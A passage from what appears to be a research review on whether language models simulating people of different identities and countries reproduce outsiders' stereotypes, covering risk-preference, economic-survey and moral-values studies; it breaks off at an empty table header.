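With six measures and four models, each question gives 24 comparisons. On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions combined, the models were closer to outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The tasks with offensive and gloomy messages showed no such effect, because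 the persona hardly changed the answers.

In one answer, GPT-4 imitated a group as an outsider might. When asked to speak about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to fully see the crowds at the border. Someone who has impaired vision would probably talk about immigration itself rather than their eyesight.

The ratings come closest to showing a shared error. For racial groups, and for groups that combine race and gender, outsiders tended to make life sound harder than members did, and the models made it sound harder still. If, hypothetically, members averaged 3.0 on the five-point scale, outsiders 3.5 and a model 4.0, the model's error would be in the same direction as the outsiders' and twice as large, so the share $s$ of the human error it reproduces would be 2. But GPT-4 exaggerated the difficulty more for White men and women than for Black men and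 women. This suggests it may describe hardship whenever a prompt names an identity, in which case the outsiders' mistake would only partly explain its answers.

The similarity to outsiders may also mean less than it seems. For many identities, insiders' and outsiders' answers didn't differ significantly, so it may not matter much which group a model's answers are closer to. Many insiders also told personal stories, which outsiders can't easily do. A model and an outsider could therefore resemble each other because both write in generalities, without sharing any false belief.

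Some outsiders may have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read the answers about life in America for four identities and estimated that 8 of the 100 outsiders writing about women had probably done so, compared with none of the women. For non-binary people, the estimates were 6 outsiders and 2 insiders. For men and Millennials, more insiders than outsiders seemed to have used one, but the models didn't resemble outsiders for either group. The numbers are small and the estimates are rough, but a single similar answer can affect a measure based on the closest match. Wang and colleagues kept these answers because they couldn't find a reliable way to filter them out.

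Even so, the results for non-binary people and people with impaired vision held for both kinds of question and most of the comparisons. They are reasonable evidence that a persona prompt can lead a model to portray some groups as outsiders see them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how often outsiders write the texts that mention these groups.

### Predicting that people calculate

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied beliefs about risk-taking but didn't look at nationality. They analysed 9,831 choices between two gambles from a dataset of 13,006, each answered by at least 15 people.

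The researchers asked models to predict one person's choice, to predict the share of people who would choose each gamble, or to make the choice themselves. The table gives the correlations for the first task when the prompt told the model to think step by step.

| | Correlation with the higher average payoff | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
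| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Real people | 0.48 | |

The published errors imply that GPT-4o predicted people would choose the gamble with the higher average payoff in about 97% of cases. A majority of real participants seem to have chosen it in only about 74%. When GPT-4o made the choices itself, they correlated with the higher payoff about as strongly as its predictions did, at 0.93.

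Without step-by-step reasoning, the models followed average payoffs much less closely, but they still weren't good at predicting people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo did best, with a correlation of 0.60, though it seemed to sometimes ignore the odds altogether.

In one follow-up test, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o predict the choices of men and women of different ages, and then those of a monkey. The predictions for the monkey were less rational than those for men and women, but correlated more strongly with real people's choices (0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55).

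Some of this may be due to the prompts, which described each person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". That phrase could reasonably serve as a cue to calculate the average payoff, so the results may exaggerate how rational a model would predict people to be without it.

Liu and colleagues have only indirect evidence on whether people make the same mistake about each other. It comes from an earlier experiment in which participants ranked 47 choices that someone had made between bags of candy by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular candy, such as the black one. For example, taking a bag that includes a black candy suggests very little when there is no other bag, but taking a single black candy instead of a bag of four others suggests a strong liking.

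Psychologists model this kind of judgement by assuming that people usually, but not always, pick what they value most:

$$p(\text{choose } j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

Here $U_j$ is the total value of the items in option $j$ to the person choosing. An observer who sees the choice can use Bayes' rule to infer those values. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those from this method, so people interpret others' choices as largely rational.

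GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97. In a version with electric shocks instead of candy, people's rankings differed more from the rational ones, and GPT-4o's correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the rational ones (0.74 at most). So the similarity isn't only due to both calculating the rational rankings correctly.

The similar ranking shows that GPT-4o and people interpret choices in a similar way. It doesn't show that they share an error, because nobody measured how much the person in the experiment really liked the candy. It also doesn't show that people would mispredict the gambles as GPT-4o did, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask people to predict them.

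They do cite Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), who found that people expect others to be closer to risk neutral than they are themselves. Hsee and Weber had found much the same in 1997. A model that always calculates the average payoff would err in the same direction. The causes could still differ, since people may fail to imagine others' fear of losing, while the model does arithmetic.

National stereotypes could help to separate these causes, because they don't always push predictions towards neutrality. Hsee and Weber's students placed foreigners further from neutral than they placed their compatriots, and a model that only calculates payoffs wouldn't reproduce that difference.

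### Models' own risky choices

Newer research suggests that some kinds of models follow average payoffs more closely than others. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the choices of 20 models with those of 360 Americans and of an imaginary player who always takes the higher average payoff. They didn't assign the models a nationality or ask them about other people's choices.

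Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems such as math problems, chose much like the imaginary player. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had a correlation of at least 0.86 with that player's choices. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5.

Neither group chose much like people. The highest correlation between people and any of the leading commercial models was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. People's correlation with the imaginary player was just 0.14, partly because the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, which Ge and colleagues had picked to highlight the ways people depart from maximising their average payoff.

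The conversational models made slightly more human-like choices than the reasoning models did, but their answers often changed when the two gambles swapped places or when the question described losses instead of gains. People were much more consistent, and in this respect more like the reasoning models. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the conversational models became more similar to people, while the reasoning models from the leading companies changed less.

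To study the effect of a model's size and age, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gave classic psychology questions to older and newer models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, again without specifying nationalities. In the first question of one pair, a person who has been given $1,000 can add $500 for certain or take a 50% chance of adding $1,000. In the second, a person who has been given $2,000 can lose $500 for certain or take a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people choose the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second.

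Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but more rational answers to questions about probabilities and forecasts. On the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. On the ten probability and forecasting questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.0 Pro two. Bini and colleagues call the probability and forecasting questions "belief-based", but they test statistical judgement, not beliefs about other people.

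The finding that larger models have more human-like preferences is compatible with the results for reasoning models, because size and training can have separate effects. Bini and colleagues began their study in 2023 and tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Ge and colleagues also found that larger models were generally both more human-like and closer to the payoff maximiser than smaller ones. Their comparisons of closely related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is what makes a model follow average payoffs.

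The evidence on model size is also limited. The difference between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku comes from a single question, and the questions are so well known that a larger model may have learned the usual human answer from a textbook.

A researcher using silicon samples who switches between reasoning and conversational models might see simulated Americans become much bolder, and could mistake this effect of the switch for a stereotype about Americans.

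### Stereotypes about inkblots

The main evidence that models don't simply share people's stereotypes comes from Zhao and colleagues' experiment with abstract art and inkblots. It compared Republicans with Democrats, men with women, extroverts with introverts, city people with country people, and morning people with night people.

In the human part of the study, 300 Americans each named three objects, three concepts and a feeling for four of 12 images. For each of the five comparisons, another 300 people predicted what members of the two groups would name. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini, used as the judge, correctly identified an answer's group from the words. Chance is 50%.

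| | Politics | Gender | Personality | City or country | Morning or night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 49.3% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| People's predictions | 65.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 74.9% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o mini in a persona | 50.5% | 50.9% | 77.3% | 55.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o mini's predictions | 90.4% | 84.9% | 99.9% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Llama in a persona | 64.0% | 59.9% | 80.9% | 72.9% | 65.0% |
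| Llama's predictions | 79.3% | 90.4% | 97.2% | 95.0% | 85.7% |

City and country people saw nearly the same things, but people expected the two groups to differ, and both models predicted an even larger difference. With Llama as the judge, accuracy was 57–79% for people's predictions and 71–99.6% for the models'.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the models' stereotypes differ from people's in kind as well as in strength. They used embeddings to map all the answers by meaning. People's predictions stayed fairly close to what people had actually seen, which suggests that they exaggerated weak but real tendencies. GPT-4o mini's predictions formed tight, separate clusters elsewhere on the map. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination" because the predicted differences matched neither the real differences nor people's exaggerations of them.

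High accuracy in judging which group a model's predictions are about doesn't by itself show that the model's stereotypes differ from people's. Suppose 70% of people predict that country people will see a tree and city people a building, and the other 30% predict the reverse. A judge who goes by the majority view will be right about 70% of these people's predictions. If a model makes the majority prediction every time, the same judge will be right 100% of the time, even though the model's stereotype is the most common human one. The human predictions came from hundreds of different people, while each model answered the same prompt 80 times. High accuracy may therefore partly reflect flattening, meaning that a model's answers vary less than people's.

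The case for hallucination depends on the map, but some of the distance between the models' answers and people's on that map may come from word choice. Their answers were already in different places when the models described the images in a persona.

The instructions could also have made the predictions more extreme. Zhao and colleagues falsely told the participants that research had found significant differences between the groups, and report giving the models the same prompts. We don't know how strong the participants' or the models' stereotypes would have been without this claim.

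In a further test, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a participant's real answers to three images and had it answer for the fourth. They call this fine-tuning, but they put the answers in the prompt and didn't retrain the model. The simulated answers were more varied than those from a simple persona, but less varied than people's. The researchers conclude that the stereotypes persisted, but the simulated answers were almost as similar between groups as within them, so they correctly showed little difference between, say, Republicans and Democrats. The test therefore shows that the model understated how much people's answers vary, but not that it invented differences between groups. The model simulated only participants' own answers, so the study didn't test whether such examples would improve a model's predictions about groups.

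It isn't clear how far these findings apply to national stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues chose the images because they have no agreed meaning, and suggest that models may match people better on familiar subjects. Few people have written about what morning people see in an inkblot, but films and news reports often portray Americans as bold. A model might therefore produce its own stereotype about the inkblot but still repeat the popular one about Americans.

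### Knowing of a misperception and sharing it

In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger compared countries, but they asked the models to predict people's guesses about others in their own country. The survey they used had asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would. On average, people's guesses were 28.7 percentage points too low.

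The table shows each method's average error in percentage points. The full prompt included facts about the country's people, economy and climate, as well as the actual share of people willing to pay.

| | Full prompt | Country name only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary regression | 4.8 | |
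| Lasso regression | 4.7 | |

Claude was about as accurate as the two regressions. The regressions had an advantage, because Powdthavee and Geiger fitted them to people's actual guesses in 80% of the countries before testing them on the rest, while the prompts contained no such guesses. However, the survey results came out in early 2024, before the reported end of the training data for Claude, Llama and Gemini, so their training data may include some of those results.

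Powdthavee and Geiger think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. Changing the country's name in the prompt made little difference to the errors, while reversing the figures for real willingness made three of the four models less accurate. All four models were less accurate for poorer countries and for those where fewer people use the internet.

Claude predicted how far off people would be, and its predictions correlated with the measured amounts at 0.77. This figure may overstate Claude's accuracy, because the predicted and measured amounts are both differences from the same real willingness, which was in the prompt. The average errors are a better guide.

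GPT-4o mini became less accurate with the full prompt because its predictions were too close to the real willingness. It predicted that people would be off by 15.4 points on average, about half their actual error, while Claude predicted 27.3 points.

These results don't show that Claude was mistaken about climate opinion. In Argentina, 62% of people were willing to pay, and people's average guess was about 38%. The full prompt included the 62% figure and an instruction to estimate people's beliefs, "not the actual willingness itself". The right answer was therefore about 38%, and a model that gave it would be predicting people's mistake without making it.

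To find out whether a model shares the misperception, a researcher has to ask it how many people in Argentina are willing to pay, without giving it the 62% figure. The table shows what different pairs of answers would mean.

| Estimate of real willingness | Estimate of people's guess | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 38% | Knows of the misperception and doesn't share it |
| 62% | 62% | Neither knows of it nor shares it |
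| 38% | 38% | Shares it, and predicts the guess without recognising it as a mistake |
| 38% | 20% | Shares it, and expects people to guess even lower |

"Knows" here only means that the model gives the right answer when asked. Powdthavee and Geiger tested the second column, so their results can't distinguish the first row from the third. Wang and colleagues' persona results are better evidence of sharing, because they asked for a group's own answers and often got answers closer to an outsider's.

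A model could also give both estimates correctly and still make mistakes when it has to act as an Argentine. *Bias Cascade* (2026) offers one possible explanation. It assumes that models understand people's beliefs and goals about as well as people do, but points out that the same beliefs and goals can lead to different actions. Knowing what people in Argentina think about climate change may therefore not be enough to simulate how many of them would pay.

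## Simulated risk and economic choices by country

Several studies have tested simulated respondents from different countries on risk and other economic preferences. They all compare the models only with people's measured answers, so they can't show whether people would make the same mistakes.

### A virtual Global Preference Survey

The largest of these studies, *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, repeated the Global Preference Survey with simulated versions of about 70,000 of the original participants, from 74 countries. Each persona prompt included one participant's age, sex, region, country and self-rated math ability. This was followed by the instruction to "make your own choice" and a survey question in the participant's language, with sums in the local currency. The models therefore answered the same first-order questions as the real participants.

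The researchers sent each question in a separate request, so a model's input never included its earlier answers. A human participant who has just turned down four gambles remembers doing so and may want to stay consistent.

The researchers tested seven models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They report eight because they ran GPT-4o-mini once in local languages and once in English, and counted it as two models. They ran the models between August 2024 and October 2025, so none of them is current.

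### Better at individuals than at countries

The models were usually right about which people in a country took more risks. Averaged over the eight runs, simulated and measured risk-taking were positively correlated in nearly 99% of countries. But the relationship was weak, and a one-point difference in simulated risk-taking corresponded to a difference of only 0.21 points in the measured index.

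Most of the 0.21 came from age, sex and math skill. It fell to 0.03 when the researchers controlled for those traits, but barely changed when they controlled for country instead. The models' answers seem to have reflected differences such as young men taking more risks than old women, and little else. Their adjustments for nationality barely helped to predict anyone's answer.

The models also got wrong how strongly these traits were related to risk-taking. In the real survey, women scored 0.18 standard deviations below men on risk-taking. The gap was 0.35 with GPT-4o and zero with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In all eight runs, math skill mattered about four times as much for risk-taking as it did in the survey.

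Knowledge about age and sex helps little in comparing countries, because every country has young men and old women. Averaging over a whole population removes most of the differences between these groups, so agreement then depends on whether the model knows something about the country itself. This is probably why the audit found that agreement got worse with aggregation.

The table shows this for each preference. Negative reciprocity means a willingness to punish unfair treatment, and positive reciprocity a willingness to return favors.

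| | Countries where simulated and real individuals correlated positively | Country-level findings reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 98.7% | 9 of 32 |
| Patience | 97.3% | 17 of 104 |
| Altruism | 92.5% | 10 of 24 |
| Negative reciprocity | 85.3% | 1 of 32 |
| Positive reciprocity | 83.3% | 2 of 16 |
| Trust | 50.7% | 8 of 56 |

The last column covers published results from the real survey, such as the finding that people in richer countries are more patient. The researchers checked whether each run produced a significant correlation with the same sign. They tested 35 results, including two about gender differences that the table leaves out, and each result counts once for each of the eight runs. GPT-4o did best, reproducing 13 of the 35. GPT-4o-mini in local languages reproduced one, fewer than the roughly two that a model with random country averages would reproduce by chance.

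Sampling noise can't explain why the models' country averages were often wrong. When the researchers split each country's participants into random halves, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.98 for real people and 0.99 for simulated ones.

The figure for trust is close to chance because it averages very different results. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers correlated positively with real ones in 85% of countries, but GPT-4o's did so in only 22%, so its predictions usually ran in the wrong direction. One likely reason is how the models linked math skill to trust. Real participants who considered themselves good at math were slightly more trusting. Four of the runs, including GPT-4o's, predicted that they would be less trusting, and the same four had negative correlations in most countries. People may well make the same mistake about who trusts others, but this was not tested.

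The simulated answers were also less varied than the real ones. The trust question has 11 possible answers, and even the model with the most varied answers used only about seven of them in a typical country.

### Do models expect collectivist countries to be cautious?

The students in Hsee and Weber's study thought Americans were more willing to take risks than Chinese people. A model could have learned the more general idea that people in individualist societies take more risks than people in collectivist ones. The audit allows a rough check of whether models' simulated choices follow this pattern.

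In the real survey, people in countries with stronger family ties are more willing to take risks (a correlation of 0.34). The cushion hypothesis predicts this, although countries with stronger family ties also tend to have lower incomes. The correlation was also positive in all eight model runs, ranging from 0.07 to 0.56, and was significant in four. This is evidence that these models, at least, do not repeat the general stereotype.

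Two other comparisons give conflicting results. The researchers divided countries into high and low scorers on cultural scales and checked whether the simulated difference in risk-taking agreed with the difference in the survey. All eight runs agreed with the survey on "embeddedness", which measures how much a society values group ties and tradition, but none agreed on individualism. The researchers counted a run as disagreeing if its difference had the opposite sign to the survey's or if only one of the two differences was significant, so the runs didn't necessarily reverse the real difference on individualism.

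Estimates of how cultural groups differ also varied from model to model. They correlated at 0.30 on average between models, compared with 0.82 for estimates of how men differ from women or young people from old. If every model had learned the same popular picture of foreign countries, their estimates of cultural differences should have been more alike. But this comparison combines all six preferences, so the models might still share a picture of which cultures take more risks.

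Gender is a more plausible example of a shared error. All eight runs exaggerated how much more altruistic women are than men, which the researchers note is consistent with earlier findings about people's beliefs. They also report that the models' errors about women were more stereotypical in countries with stronger gender stereotypes.

That second result may be misleading. Real differences between men and women on the survey are larger in countries with more gender equality, so a model that simulated the same difference everywhere would overstate it in less equal countries and appear to have learned those countries' stereotypes. For most of the models, the simulated differences were not clearly related to the strength of local stereotypes, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from the real survey data.

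### China and the United States on the survey's index

None of these results singles out China and the United States, and the Global Preference Survey is a poor benchmark for testing this stereotype. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026) lists whether each of 16 countries scores above or below the world average of zero on the survey's six preferences. China scores below average on risk-taking, and the United States does not.

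In the survey, Americans are more willing to take risks, as Hsee and Weber's students predicted but contrary to what Hsee and Weber measured. A model that makes simulated Americans bolder would therefore match the survey but not the coin flips. With the survey as the benchmark, the students' prediction is correct, so there is no mistake for a model to repeat, and a researcher couldn't tell whether the model's output reflects how people answer or only the stereotype.

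The Americans' higher score could still come from the self-ratings in the index rather than the gambles. The survey's gambles are close to Hsee and Weber's, but researchers can't compare simulated and real answers to the gambles alone, because the public data include each person's combined score but not their separate answers.

### Lotteries in four cities

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used only gambles, not self-ratings, in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* They took the choices of 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing from earlier transport surveys. They then had GPT-4o and o1-mini simulate each person, using a prompt that gave the person's age, gender, city, country, education and income.

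To summarise the choices, they estimated each person's relative risk aversion, $r$. The model behind it assumes that a sum of money $x$ has the value

$$U(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r},$$

or $\ln x$ if $r$ is exactly 1. People then choose the option with the higher average value. Someone with an $r$ of 0 cares only about the average payoff. A positive $r$ means that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, which makes a person risk-averse, and a negative $r$ means that they are risk-seeking. The model is called "constant relative risk aversion" because multiplying all the sums by the same number never changes the choice.

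One of the Sydney gambles paid either 50 cents or 20 dollars with equal chances. Someone with an $r$ of 0.42, the average for the real participants, gives 20 dollars a value of about 9.8 and 50 cents a value of about 1.15. The average of these values is about 5.5, which is also the value of a sure 7.33 dollars, so this person would take a sure 8 dollars over the gamble but not a sure 6. The same calculation for the simulated participants gives very different sure amounts.

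| | Average $r$ in Sydney | Sure sum worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who cares only about the average payoff | 0 | $10.25 |
| Real participants | 0.420 | $7.33 |
| o1-mini | 0.641 | $5.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.387 | $1.72 |

The actual alternatives to this gamble were sure payments of 8, 6 and 4 dollars. A person with GPT-4o's $r$ would take the sure payment every time, even 4 dollars over a gamble worth more than 10 dollars on average.

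Here are the averages for all four cities, with prompts in English.

| | Real participants | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

GPT-4o was more cautious than the real participants in all four cities. Song and colleagues conclude that both models are more cautious than people, but o1-mini was less cautious than the participants in Hong Kong. In every city, o1-mini was closer to the participants than GPT-4o was, though the two models did not differ significantly in Dhaka.

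The models' caution is surprising because Song and colleagues prompted them to focus on "comparing the differences in expected values between the options". In the research by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always choose the option with the higher average payoff, but it reasoned step by step, whereas Song and colleagues asked for the answer alone. A model's general willingness to take risks evidently depends heavily on the task and the instructions, so the level of $r$ is weak evidence of how the model represents people in any nation.

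The differences between cities are more relevant. Real participants in Nanjing were less risk-averse than those in Sydney, contrary to the stereotype that Chinese people are more cautious than Australians, and both models reproduced this difference. GPT-4o also put all four cities in the correct order, although its estimates were much too high. The estimates from o1-mini were more accurate, but it got the order wrong and made Dhaka the most cautious city. Song and colleagues argue that the models apply much the same attitude to risk everywhere, but GPT-4o's averages are further apart than the real ones.

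Participants didn't all face the same kind of gamble. In Sydney and Hong Kong, they chose between a gamble and a sure sum. In Dhaka and Nanjing, they chose between a safer and a riskier gamble. GPT-4o's choices were extremely cautious for Sydney and Hong Kong and much less so for the other two cities, and the real participants were also more cautious in Sydney and Hong Kong. If a sure sum is especially attractive, the difference in gambles alone could put the cities in nearly the right order, even if nationality had no effect on the model's choices. It would also explain why GPT-4o's estimates for Hong Kong and Nanjing, both in China, are further apart than those for any other two cities.

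Hong Kong and Sydney make a better comparison because their gambles had the same structure. However, all the sums in Hong Kong were 100 times as large. If both surveys used local currency, the Hong Kong stakes were still worth more than ten times as much. Under constant relative risk aversion, this difference shouldn't affect people's choices, but the students in Hsee and Weber's research took fewer risks when more money was at stake.

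The samples were also very different. The participants in Dhaka were all taxi drivers, which the prompt didn't mention, while about 80% of those in Sydney were men and their average age was 29. Even the measured differences between these cities are therefore not reliable estimates of differences between the countries.

### Does it help to ask in the local language?

One might expect a model to simulate people in Nanjing better in Chinese. Song and colleagues found that it did worse.

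| | Real participants | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

All four errors were larger in Chinese. GPT-4o's error for Nanjing more than tripled, from 0.23 to 0.82, while the other three grew by 0.02 to 0.12.

For Nanjing, the Chinese prompt made GPT-4o's simulated people more cautious, which fits a stereotype of Chinese people as cautious. For Hong Kong, it made o1-mini's simulated people less cautious, when they were already bolder than the real people. So the Chinese prompts didn't consistently bring out a stereotype. Song and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from English text and understand Chinese less well. The translation may also have changed the emphasis of the instructions, and the researchers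 tested only one version in each language.

The audit also compared GPT-4o-mini's results in English and in local languages. The model reproduced seven of the 35 country-level findings in English and one in local languages. Within countries, its results on trust were better in local languages, with positive correlations in 84% of countries, compared with 36% in English.

A programming error makes this comparison less reliable. In the local-language run, whenever the model rated itself 0 out of 10, the program treated the answer as missing and prompted the model again until it gave a different number. The researchers fixed this before the English run, so only that run could include ratings of 0. Trust and about half of the risk index depend on these self-ratings.

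### Synthetic members of small-scale societies

González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja report a more favorable result in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*. They simulated six small-scale societies, including the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and the Yanomami of the Amazon rainforest. They gave the model a detailed description of each society, which they call a cultural profile, instead of just naming the society and relying on what the model already associated with it.

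They built each simulated person in three steps:

1. They collected information about the society, either from a model's own knowledge or by searching the web.
2. A model, usually Claude 3 Opus, turned the information into a profile covering daily life, kinship, the economy and values.
3. They gave the profile to GPT-3.5 and told it to respond as a typical member of that society.

The simulated people then played economic games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the second has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the split, and then both get nothing. A third experiment tested the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it.

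Behaviour varied considerably between the six simulated societies, and none was purely selfish. Where experiments with real members existed, González Bonorino and colleagues found that the simulated choices "qualitatively" resembled the real ones, which is a much looser standard than matching averages. Avoiding pure selfishness is an especially easy test, since a model that always offers half of the money would pass it for every society.

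González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may also have included the results of the real experiments. If a society is much studied, a web search can turn up articles about those experiments too. The simulated players might then be repeating published results instead of working out how a Hadza hunter would behave. This problem doesn't arise for societies nobody has studied, but the simulated players' answers can't be compared with real ones until someone does the fieldwork.

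Profiles could also include outsiders' ideas about a society. The example search results for the Hadza include a National Geographic page and a blog post claiming that the tribe's lifestyle is "depression-proof". Neither appears to be the Hadza's own account. If popular writing romanticises a society, the society's profile may do the same, and a model that follows its instructions perfectly could still repeat the outsiders' mistake. Testing this would require asking people who have read the same pages to predict the Hadza's choices.

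### Training a model on a country's scores

Two of the same researchers later tried a method that doesn't depend on descriptions. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues trained a separate version of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for each of 16 countries. They used 658 invented situations, each with two possible responses, such as a more trusting one and a less trusting one. If a country scored above the world average on trust in the Global Preference Survey, they trained its version to favor the more trusting response. Otherwise, they trained it to favor the less trusting one. They did the same for the survey's other five preferences.

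They then asked each version questions from another survey, the World Values Survey, without naming a country. The table compares these versions with the ordinary model, which was given the country's name. Each figure is a correlation between the countries' rankings. Patience is missing because its two questions gave contradictory results.

| | Ordinary model and Global Preference Survey | Trained versions and Global Preference Survey | Trained versions and real answers to the same questions |
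|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.07 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Risk-taking | −0.11 | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| Positive reciprocity | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Negative reciprocity | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Altruism | −0.23 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The ordinary model's ranking of countries by risk had almost no correlation with the measured ranking (−0.11), but with only 16 countries the uncertainty is very large (−0.72 to 0.51). The questions also covered economic values and avoiding fares on public transport, which may have little to do with whether someone would bet on a coin flip. The result is therefore not good evidence that the model misjudges national risk preferences.

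Training made the model follow the Global Preference Survey more closely on most preferences, with a large improvement for trust. But it didn't clearly make the model answer like people in the countries studied. Across all questions, about 49% of a trained version's answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 37% for the ordinary model when given the country's name.

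China and the United States are on the same side of the average for every preference except risk-taking. The Chinese and American versions therefore received the same training except in situations about risk, where the American version learned to favor the bolder response and the Chinese version the more cautious one. This matches the survey, but it also teaches the model the same mistaken prediction that Hsee and Weber's students made. A developer who wants to correct how a model represents a country first has to decide which measurement the model should match.

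### Newer models and the missing replication

There is little evidence on newer models. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to study choices between different lives, but only for Americans. *Beyond WEIRD* used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans, Saudis and Emiratis answer questions about sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation. The simulated answers correlated less well with real ones outside the United States. The questions were mostly about attitudes and knowledge, so we can learn little about gambling from this study.

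None of these studies gave a model Hsee and Weber's questionnaire. Doing so would take little work, since it has only 28 questions per person and the published averages include both the students' choices and their predictions. The same model could also answer the Global Preference Survey's self-rating question. If it made Americans bolder in their self-ratings but more cautious in the coin flips, its answers would match the measured pattern on both. If it made them bolder on both, the stereotype would be a much better explanation.

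## Simulated moral judgements by country

Most of the risk studies had a model make choices in the role of someone from a given country. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, the largest study of moral values, instead had models estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire. Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari compared these estimates with the answers of 90,802 people in those countries (93,198 in an earlier version of the paper). The models overestimated how much people in some Western countries care about moral values and underestimated how much people in some non-Western countries do.

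### The ratings and the distance score

The questionnaire is Atari and colleagues' revised version, which has six statements for each of six moral values. The scale runs from 1 ("Does not describe me at all") to 5 ("Describes me extremely well"), according to *The immorality of too much money*, which used the same questionnaire in 20 countries.

PsyPost reports that Zewail and colleagues weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. For example, if women made up 70% of a country's participants but only half of its population, each woman's answers would get a weight of about 0.71 and each man's about 1.67.

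The researchers asked the models every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers. Asking about 36 statements for 48 countries ten times produces 17,280 answers per model, so the total corresponds to six versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

To summarise a model's error for a country, they calculated the Euclidean distance between its estimates and people's ratings:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{f=1}^{6} (G_f - H_f)^2}$$

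Here $G_f$ is the model's estimate for value $f$ and $H_f$ is the average human rating. If a model's estimates are 0.3 points too high for all six values, the distance is $\sqrt{6 \times 0.09}$, or about 0.73. The distance is the same if all six are 0.3 points too low, or if three are too high and three too low by that amount. It therefore measures the size of the errors but not their direction. This table shows the direction.

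| | Error | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Overall moral concern | Too high | Some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia |
| Overall moral concern | Too low | Some non-Western countries, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia |
| Care and Authority | Too high | Western countries |
| Equality and Purity | Too low | Most countries, especially less Westernised ones |

The distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4o was more accurate about overall moral concern in Western countries, according to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026).

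Some of these errors have little to do with nationality. A model that underestimates Purity by the same amount in every country still gets the differences between countries right. Only errors that vary by country matter for national stereotypes.

### What the errors mean for national gaps

Suppose a model overestimates Americans' overall moral concern by 0.2 points and underestimates Nigerians' by 0.2 points. The model's gap between the two countries is then 0.4 points more favourable to Americans than the measured gap. Whether the model reverses the measured gap, exaggerates it or changes it in some other way depends on how Americans and Nigerians rate themselves. The figures in this table are invented.

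| Measured gap (Americans minus Nigerians) | Model's gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
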